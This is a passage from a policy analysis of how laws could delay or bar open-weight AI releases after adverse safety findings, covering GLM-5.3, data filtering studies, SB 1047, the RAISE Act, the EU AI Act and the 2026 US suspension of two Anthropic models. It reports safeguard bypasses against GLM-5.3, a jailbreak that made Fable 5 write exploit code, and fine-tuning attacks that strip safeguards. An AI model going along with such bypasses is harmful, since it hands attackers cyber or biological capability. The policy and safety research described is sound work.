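The clearest example of a delay to an open-weight release was voluntary. On 14 August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls. Selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments during that time (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Z.ai wrote in its model card for *GLM-5.3* that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". On one test of turning software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4, against 24.4 for GLM-5.2. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying weights (eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US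 Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*).

Z.ai published the weights on 28 August (Cornelißen 2026, *GLM-5.3*). There is little sign that the two weeks made the model itself much safer. Using simple techniques, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*) got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but bias alone would not easily explain so large a gap.

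The delay did give defenders some time. On the day of the announcement, Z.ai also opened a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. Anthropic had taken the same approach in April, with a longer delay, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to trusted partners. Fasano and colleagues say those partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before comparable models reached attackers.

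A fixed waiting period therefore makes sense for a finding about hacking, because each flaw defenders repair makes the model a little less dangerous, even if its weights never change. Biology has no close equivalent to a software patch. Stricter screening of DNA orders helps, but new vaccines and better disease surveillance take far longer than a month. If the finding concerns biological weapons, as in the invented case, the world will be about as vulnerable on day 31 as on day 1. A hold suits that finding better, provided the developer can do something to end it.

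### What mitigation can mean for published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, a mitigation has to be built into the model and survive further training by other people. The best-supported way to achieve this is to keep dangerous material out of the training data from the start.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on the full data. For the others, they removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list linked to dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of documents. A gentler version used a small classifier to avoid removing harmless documents during the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

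The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions about dangerous biology and about as well on everything else. To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the filtered models on the kind of text that had been filtered out. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens, which was more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly weakened the safeguards added after training.

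These are good results for a cheap method, but an authority could not yet accept it as a mitigation for a frontier model. The test questions measure textbook knowledge related to weapons, not the ability to help someone build one. Kimi K3 is about 400 times larger than the models in the experiment. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when the researchers supplied it, for example in a scientific paper's abstract. An added safeguard reduced this, but no defence in the study withstood every attack in combination. O'Brien and colleagues note, however, that a person who can find the right paper has less need of the model. Casper and colleagues doubt that this much resistance to further training is a serious barrier, because even thousands of steps can be cheap.

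Newer work has strengthened the protection on a small scale. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered the data and also pushed the model away from the unwanted knowledge at intervals during its main training, using medical text as a stand-in for dangerous material. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. Such a method can also make a model less useful, since few users would want a general-purpose model that knows no medicine.

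It is less clear how well filtering works in larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models, but the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss roughly in half and saw no clear effect compared with a similar model trained without the cut. Half of a very large dataset may still be enough to learn from. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole scientific field. It does less for niche topics, and nobody knows whether it can separate attack from defence in computer security.

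Timing is the main problem for a developer under a hold. Filtering takes place before or during the main training run, but an evaluator tests the finished model. The developer in the invented case learns of the finding 30 days before release. To use filtering, the best-supported mitigation, it would have to retrain the model from scratch, which would take months and might cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

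A different technique could shorten this delay. The study of protein models describes a training method that concentrates dangerous knowledge in a small group of parameters, which the developer can then delete. One training run produces a full model for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. The developer has to plan for this before training starts. A law that puts release on hold after an adverse finding might encourage developers to plan ahead, because they could then respond to the finding in weeks.

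### Ending a hold because the release adds little

A developer may also argue that it has nothing to mitigate, because publication would barely change what attackers can do. OpenAI reasoned partly in this way about gpt-oss. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it considered whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to the company's "High" level of danger and whether releasing that model would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

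OpenAI answered the first question with its deliberately dangerous version of gpt-oss. Its researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version stayed below "High". On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. In SecureBio's tests, the maliciously tuned version scored about 3 to 5 points higher on average than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. OpenAI had not tuned the rival models for harm, so the true difference may have been smaller.

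The test is a good template for a statute because it examines what an attacker could turn the weights into. But gpt-oss passed because it was not very dangerous. A developer whose model has crossed the threshold would have to rely on the second question alone and show that equally dangerous weights were already public. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and Z.ai, warns that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, even if each one looks acceptable. If every developer may slightly exceed the most dangerous open model, the comparison will not limit how dangerous open models become.

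The argument will come up often because open models are catching up. UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that they trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months in hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. If a hold on one American developer lasts much longer than that, a foreign laboratory may well have published a similar model. The hold will have delayed the release of such a model, but the reason for continuing it will be weak. A sensible statute would let the developer apply for release on this ground, but would require a check that the rival model is as dangerous as the developer claims, including after an attacker has modified it.

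### Releasing less than the full weights

Concordia AI and Z.ai sort models into three zones. A model belongs in the green zone, and can be released with open weights, only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original and versions that other people might modify. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages the release, for example by giving access to vetted researchers, allowing downloads for approved users, or offering the model as a service on its own servers while evaluation of the weights continues. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release until a new evaluation.

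A hosted service is the strongest of these. Customers can use the model, the developer earns money from it, and filters and monitoring keep working. It disadvantages people who wanted the weights themselves, such as a hospital that can't send patient records to an outside server or a researcher who needs to look inside the model. A law can leave this option open by only prohibiting the developer from publishing the weights during the hold. In the invented case, the developer could then launch its service on 31 March as planned.

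Staged access keeps more of the benefits of openness, but each additional person with a copy can leak the model. Staging mitigates risk if the developer changes its plan because of what it learns in the first stage. If the weights go out two weeks later whatever the partners report, staging only delays the release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models and have set no date for opening them to everyone.

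Some technical options fall between withholding a model and releasing it in full. The developer can publish part of the model and keep the rest on its server, tie the model to particular secure hardware, or publish it in encrypted form. Casper and colleagues find all three methods immature. Attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part of a split model, and encryption is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a frontier model.

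Publishing a smaller model is more likely to work. The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai cites evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models. A smaller model may therefore stay below the threshold even after an attacker removes its safeguards. It needs its own worst-case test and will disappoint users who wanted the best model, but researchers and small companies can run and alter it themselves.

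### When a delay becomes a ban

None of these remedies leads to publication of the original weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a joint agenda by AI safety researchers, acknowledges that some models, if released as open weights, might enable acute forms of misuse even with safeguards. If a statute delays release of such a model until there is an effective mitigation, and nobody has one, the delay continues indefinitely, regardless of who has to show that a mitigation works.

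A hold can become a ban in effect. At present it probably would for a frontier model with a well-founded finding on biological weapons, unless equally dangerous weights were already public. The ban would cover only that model's weights, so the developer could still offer a hosted service or release a smaller model. It might end if research on filtering and related methods succeeds at full scale. A waiting period can't become a ban in this way because it ends on a set date, even if the danger is unchanged.

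A developer needs to know what would end a delay so that it can decide whether to spend money on another round of safety work or give up on publishing the weights. A refusal with stated reasons is also easier to challenge than a review that never finishes. Legislators may still be tempted to leave the end of the delay vague, because a delay sounds milder than a ban and is easier to vote for. Vagueness also lets an official keep asking for more data and never have to defend a refusal.

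The 2016 chemicals law is a partial model, since it requires the authority to reach one of several stated conclusions. A statute on open weights could begin with a hold of, say, 90 days after an adverse finding. By the end of the hold, the authority would have to lift it, allow release on conditions, or issue a written order against publication. If the reason for the order is that no known mitigation survives modification of the weights, the authority should state that in the order. The statute would also have to define "survives", including the skill and budget of the attacker that the evaluator must imitate.

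The statute needs a rule for what happens if the authority misses the 90-day deadline, or the authority will overrun it as EPA has overrun its own. For an adverse finding on an open-weight model, it is safer to extend the hold once, briefly, and require the head of the authority to decide personally before the extension ends. If the authority still makes no decision, the statute should treat its silence as a refusal that the developer can challenge immediately. An order against publication could then be reviewed every six months, or sooner if someone demonstrates a new mitigation or publishes comparable weights.

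## How can a finding bar release altogether?

A law can bar a release in three ways. It can directly forbid any release that carries too much risk, so the ban applies before any official acts. It can require the developer to get approval, which the authority can refuse. Or it can let an agency or court issue an order against a particular model. Any of these could keep the weights in the invented case off the internet. They differ in who has to act before day 30, which largely determines whether the bar works for open weights.

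### A ban that applies by itself

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, was the first prominent attempt at a statutory ban. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have stopped a developer from making such a model "available for commercial or public, or foreseeably public, use" if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

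New York's RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it in 2025, had a shorter version of California's ban. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model" if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or $1 billion of damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime. If a person used a model's help to attack a power grid, California's ban would have applied, but New York's might not have, however great the damage.

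The word "unreasonable" comes from negligence law, in which a court weighs the likelihood and severity of a harm against the burden of avoiding it. An adverse finding is therefore evidence under a ban on unreasonable risk, but it does not itself trigger the ban. A court could accept that a model gives novices some help with a biological weapon and still decide that the risk was reasonable because the help was slight. The ban could also apply to a model that no evaluator had criticised.

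Both texts covered open weights. New York defined deployment to include making a model available for modification or copying. California's ban also covered "derivatives", including copies that other people had fine-tuned with less than a set amount of computing power. A developer therefore had to consider what an attacker could turn the weights into. California's bill also required developers to be able to shut down their models, but this applied only to copies they controlled.

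California's bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, but other models large enough for the bill to cover did not count as alternative sources. A developer could have defended itself by showing that the information was in a textbook, but not that an equally large rival model gave the same answers.

Under a ban of this kind, no authority can clear the model in advance, so the developer first decides, at its own risk, whether it can release the model. The ban applies only while the risk is unreasonable, so it ends without anyone lifting it once the developer makes the model safe enough. If the state attorney general disagrees with the developer's decision, they can sue, and a court decides. In New York, the attorney general could have sought a court order to stop the release (an injunction) or a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation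 and up to $30 million for later ones.

An injunction is useful only if the attorney general knows about the danger in time. The original RAISE Act required developers to keep detailed records of their test results, but not to send them to the state. The attorney general received the developer's safety protocol, which describes how it tests and protects its models. The attorney general might therefore have learned of an adverse finding only after the weights were public, when the main remedy would have been the fine. The act applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, so a first fine would have been less than a tenth of what the developer had spent.

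### Why neither ban survived

SB 1047 passed the California Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, when a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has no general ban on risky releases.

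New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, according to the article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Technology companies had lobbied against the original version. The amendment removed the ban, and Hochul presented the new version as building on California's law to give the two states a common standard. California had already dropped the ban from its own law.

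The New York State Senate's amendment still defines deployment to include making a model available for others to use or modify, so open-weight releases count. But the duties are now mainly about disclosure. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a guide for the insurance industry, describes a transparency report and a new office with rulemaking power in the state's Department of Financial Services.

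No developer ever had to apply either ban to a real model, so nobody knows how strictly courts would have read "unreasonable risk". Because the phrase was vague, developers could not be sure in advance which releases were legal. A precise threshold, such as a score on a named test, would have been easier to follow, but it would also have been easier to game and would have gone out of date quickly.

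### A ban on superintelligence, and the AI Threat Prevention Act

A statute can also ban a category of system, whatever an evaluator concludes about its risk. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed such a ban in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, defined as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part of the definition also covers systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level, which is important for weights that anyone can alter. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

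Besides banning a category of AI, the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to "uplift" the design of a biological weapon, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Only a test can establish whether a system has that ability, and the model in the invented case might well fail it. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

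A newer proposal is closer to a ban based on test results. On 4 December 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published an *AI Threat Prevention Act* by Hamza Chaudhry. It would ban the most dangerous AI systems and require independent safety testing before the use or deployment of systems that could enable cyberattacks, help build chemical and biological weapons, or evade human control. The institute's announcement names no sponsor in Congress, so for now this is an advocacy group's draft. The announcement includes only a brief summary, which leaves the definition of the banned systems, the deciding authority and any appeal to the full text.

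If the act fixes a capability threshold, the ban could apply automatically, as in SB 1047. If an agency has to judge each set of test results, developers would in effect need its approval. The Future of Life Institute recommended something like the second arrangement to the Senate in 2024. Independent auditors would have had the authority to prohibit a release, and the developer would have had to prove that its system was suitable.

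### Refusing a required approval

When a law requires approval, the developer may not release the model until the authority agrees. The authority doesn't have to go to court, and it doesn't have to act quickly, because the weights stay unpublished in the meantime. A refusal lasts until a later application succeeds or the developer wins an appeal. The United States already regulates medicines this way. If the FDA decides it cannot approve a drug, it sends the company a letter listing the deficiencies, and the company can correct them and apply again.

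The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, wrote model legislation that would apply this approach to AI. Independent auditors would certify that a frontier model had sufficient safeguards. A new federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would review the audits and could demand more safeguards before it issued a deployment permit. The Sanders–Casar bill would also require final approval from the new department it would create before public deployment.

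Unlike an FDA hold on a drug trial, an approval rule applies to every covered model, not only those with an adverse finding. Developers of harmless models therefore have to wait too, and a backlog like the EPA's could halt all releases.

China operates the most extensive approval system for AI, although it is officially a filing system. Its 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI require a security assessment and an algorithm filing from anyone who offers the mainland public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which includes most general chatbots. The company tests its service against a national standard and submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Officials can run their own tests and send the application back. The company cannot lawfully launch the service without completing the filing,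 so a refusal to accept it bars release.

These assessments are mostly about content. The technical standard lists 31 risks, starting with political content, followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of other people's rights. One test uses a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. A model could pass and still give an expert dangerous help in virology. Chinese authorities have discussed the misuse of AI for biological weapons in separate guidance, but the filing system wasn't built to handle findings on that subject.

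The system also does not clearly cover the publication of weights. The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, including through an API, and exclude companies and research institutes that develop the technology without offering it to that public. On this wording, Moonshot needed a filing for a public Kimi K3 chatbot in China but not for the weights it published on 27 July. A Chinese business that builds a public chatbot on those weights may need its own filing, but someone who downloads them in another country does not. The government could still informally press a company to withhold weights, but Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 was voluntary.

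### An order against one model

Where the law bars release by specific order, the developer may release the model unless an authority decides that this particular model meets the legal test and issues an order. The order lasts for the period it states, or until the authority withdraws it or a court overturns it.

Several American proposals use this route. A bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The companies would have to build the technical means to do so, which can work only on copies on their own servers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that includes a power to block models. The *FRONTIER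 Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would also provide for orders. So would a draft by Anthropic, which limits government action to imminent catastrophic risks, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026).

The European Union already has this power. Its AI Act applies special rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a status that the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of smaller open-weight models are exempt from some paperwork, but there is no such exemption for a model with systemic risk. The powers in Articles 90 to 93 lead from a warning to a possible bar:

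- Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the EU's AI Office a reasoned alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level.
- Article 91 lets the European Commission demand documents and information from the developer.
- Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts, with access through an API or to the source code.
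- Article 93 lets the Commission request that the developer mitigate the risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The AI Office can open an evaluation on its own initiative, without an expert alert. The Commission can request mitigation if the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. To request a restriction, withdrawal or recall, it need only meet the article's general condition that the request is necessary and appropriate. But EU law requires the Commission's measures to be proportionate, so it would find it hard to defend a harsher measure on weaker evidence. Before the Commission requests a measure, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers suitable mitigations, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. The developer also has procedural rights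 and can challenge a decision in the EU's courts.

A developer that does not comply with the Commission's request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the limit would be €300 million, a much stronger deterrent than New York's original $10 million.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. Practice has had little time to develop, and the hardest questions about open weights remain unsettled.

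One of these is whether the Commission can act before release. The act defines a provider partly as someone who places a model on the market, so it is doubtful that the powers reach a company that has not yet released a model. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model has met or will meet the systemic-risk threshold, so officials should know that a large model exists. But companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to submit their detailed risk report by the time they put the model on the market. If that report arrives on the day the developer publishes the weights, the Commission cannot use it to prevent the release.

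Another is what a recall could achieve afterwards. For AI systems, the act describes a recall as a measure to retrieve the system from its deployers, take it out of service or disable it, but it does not define recall separately for models. A developer could delete its own download page, ask hosting sites to remove their copies and tell known business customers to stop using the model. It could not reach people who had downloaded the model anonymously. It might also lack a contractual right to make users stop, since popular open licences such as Apache 2.0, which OpenAI used for gpt-oss, grant a perpetual and irrevocable copyright licence. A recall would still make the model harder to find and discourage law-abiding companies from building on it.

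### The invented case under each kind of bar

| Kind of bar | Who decides | What triggers it | How long it lasts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory ban | The developer, then a court if the state sues | Risk above the level in the statute | As long as the risk stays above that level | A safer model or a changed situation; nobody has to lift the ban |
| Refused approval | An agency | The developer fails to satisfy the agency | Until a later application succeeds | Approval of a new application, or an appeal |
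| Specific order | An agency, minister or court | A decision that this model meets the legal test | As long as the order states | Expiry, withdrawal or a successful challenge |

Suppose again that the evaluator's report arrives on 1 March 2027 and that the developer wants to publish the weights on 31 March.

Under the original RAISE clause, the developer's lawyers have to judge whether publishing the weights would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A cautious company cancels the release, while a bolder one decides that the trial with novices was flawed and releases on schedule. If an employee alerts the attorney general on 20 March, the state has 11 days to study the evidence and persuade a judge to block the release. If nobody does, the company publishes the weights, and the state may then take two years to win a fine.

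Under an approval rule, the developer cannot publish the weights until the agency approves, so the developer, rather than the agency, needs a quick decision. Suppose the developer applies, the agency's biologists agree with the evaluator, and the agency refuses on 25 March. If the biologists had needed until September, the weights would have remained unpublished in the meantime. After a refusal, the developer can offer the model as a hosted service, if the law treats that separately, or retrain the model and apply again.

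The authority has to finish a specific order by 30 March. The order could forbid publishing the weights or any modified version with the same capability, while allowing a hosted service. If the authority is still drafting on 31 March, the developer may publish, and an order on 2 April would do little to recall weights already published.

A power to issue orders therefore needs an automatic pause before it, or the developer will often release the model before the authority can act. With a short pause after an adverse finding, an order can be nearly as protective as an approval rule, and developers without such a finding need no permission. The remaining weakness is that the evaluator may fail to flag a dangerous model. Under an approval rule, officials would review that model again, but they would rely largely on the same tests.

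### Is a bar justified?

The case for a bar is strongest when the finding is sound and no known mitigation survives changes to the weights. There is then no known fix to wait for during a delay, and advice leaves the decision with the company that profits from the release. According to Roll Call, Casar argues that relying on companies' voluntary commitments, based on their own tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry". That is an exaggeration, since most software is sold without anyone's permission, but it is true of medicines and nuclear power stations, which are the better comparison for a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

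A bar can discourage the testing it depends on. If a finding can block a release, a developer has a reason to test gently or hire a lenient evaluator. The problem is worst under a statutory ban that relies on the developer's own records, because a company that tests carefully creates evidence against itself. Compulsory tests by an outside evaluator would reduce the problem.

Some critics worry more about how officials would use the power to bar a release. A government might use it against a company it dislikes, or to favour large companies with closed models over smaller ones that publish weights. Written criteria and published reasons make this harder but not impossible. In the United States, the objection is also constitutional. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) classifies restrictions on open-weight release as a form of prior restraint.

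The most common objection in Washington is foreign availability. An American bar stops American developers, but if a Chinese company publishes equally capable weights, attackers can use those, and the United States has given up the benefits of openness for nothing. Some people in the technology industry therefore reject a compulsory pause without an international agreement. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, links to a post in which Trump wrote that President Xi Jinping had announced that China would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI". That is wrong as a description of Chinese law, which has a filing system for services offered to the public, but it is much closer to the truth for the publication of weights.

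The objection is strong if comparable weights are already online, and the developer should then be able to have the bar lifted, as with a hold. It is weaker if it rests on a forecast that they will be. UK AISI estimates a gap of 4 to 7 months in hacking ability, so a bar on a frontier model could deny attackers that level of ability for several months. Even in biology, where defenders gain less from a delay, people who would misuse the model would have less time to try.

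Foreign developers may also progress more slowly if American developers hold back their models, because they can fine-tune published weights or train their own models on a strong model's answers (distillation). But this effect may be small, because Chinese companies produced Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two of the strongest open-weight models of the summer of 2026, and an American bar on publication would not have applied to either. The EU's powers extend to foreign companies that place models on the European market, but not to a copy on a server elsewhere.

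An agreement between governments would answer the objection more fully. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that any practical plan to slow AI progress needs a policy on China. It discusses an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes tighter export controls and a deal with China that would require tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. No such deal exists, so a legislature has to decide what to do about rival models. The sensible approach is to require proof that equally dangerous weights are already public, the same proof required to end a hold. Otherwise any developer could escape the bar by predicting that a competitor would soon be less careful.

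Congress is unlikely to decide soon whether an adverse finding should bar release. In September Senators Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their testing bill, but it would not make release depend on a good result. Solender reported that most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson had warned against rules that would "smother American innovation". In June the federal government used export controls to stop access to two Anthropic models without needing a new statute.

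## What happened when the US government suspended two AI models in June 2026?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models offline for 18 days because of a reported weakness in their safeguards. No American authority had previously come so close to barring a model over a safety finding. But the finding came after release, and no statute on AI evaluations gave it legal force. The department used export-control law, which exists mainly to keep sensitive goods and know-how from foreign adversaries.

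### From release to shutdown and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to get round Fable 5's safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the release (iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

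At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The National Security Agency was among the users who lost access, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

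On 26 June Lutnick allowed about 100 organisations to use Mythos 5 again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the terms, which also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed offline until Lutnick withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

### Two accounts of the finding

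The finding came from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, publicly gave the government's side, which Rozenshtein (2026) summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that the weakness enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

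Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

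This comparison is the best public evidence of how serious the finding was, and it favours Anthropic. But it comes from the company that had the most to lose, and it covers only what the Amazon report contained. The government could have answered it by publishing its own evaluation. It is less clear whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first. The person close to the company said the administration made contact on the same Friday as the letter, so any warning probably came only hours before it.

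Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also stops harmless programming requests more often. CAISI tested both the old safeguards and the new ones, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If that verdict applies to the old safeguards too, the government's own testers thought highly of protection that the government had judged inadequate.

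Anthropic, not CAISI, announced that verdict. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, administration officials had reportedly told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations. But CAISI's assessments of Chinese models still appeared in July.

### The terms for lifting the order

In the 30 June letter, Lutnick tied the withdrawal to three commitments by Anthropic, which Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists:

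- to look for security risks and deal with them proactively;
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to report malicious activity to the government.

None of these is a technical threshold that another developer could aim for. Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The detailed terms of those commitments remain undisclosed, as Spencer Fane points out. On X, Lutnick described the two weeks of work as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

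On the day the 18-day ban ended, Anthropic also published promises to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards before broad release, tell officials quickly about serious bypasses, and provide computing power for joint research. The executive order of 2 June had left such early access voluntary.

Anthropic and the government reached this settlement through private negotiation. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick, and that chief executive Dario Amodei's absence from the talks reduced friction. Officials told the company that they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns. By contrast, a company facing an FDA clinical hold gets written reasons and a deadline for the agency's reply, and it should make no difference who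 represents the company.

### The "is informed" letter

The Export Administration Regulations restrict exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS usually publishes lists of controlled items and restricted buyers, but it can also use an "is informed" letter to notify one company privately that a certain kind of transaction needs a licence, effective immediately.

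BIS has fairly regularly sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that those letters concern buyers that may be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction, and that they often precede public rules. It calls the Anthropic order's breadth unprecedented because the order applied to every foreign national in the world.

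Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, allows an "is informed" letter if there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or end user in China, Russia or certain other countries. Lutnick asserted that risk in the letter. But the regulation, as published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, defines such an end use as developing, making, operating or repairing listed military items in support of a military intelligence body. According to the essay, Lutnick never explained which of these uses Fable or Mythos would enable, or why a rule about named countries justified a ban on all foreigners. The department could reply that a narrower ban would not keep the models' output from those countries, since users in friendly countries could pass it on, but American users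 could pass it on too.

The same regulation requires BIS to review licence applications "with a presumption of denial". Anthropic's formal way out of the order was to apply for a licence, which BIS would refuse by default.

The second provision, section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, covers emerging technologies and allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". But these controls apply to technology that the government has already identified through an interagency process with a notice and comment period. On a natural reading, the department need not wait for detailed regulations, but it must still identify the technology first. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick on 18 June whether the department had followed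 that process, what evidence he had, whether Anthropic had been able to remedy the problem, and who would decide when access could return.

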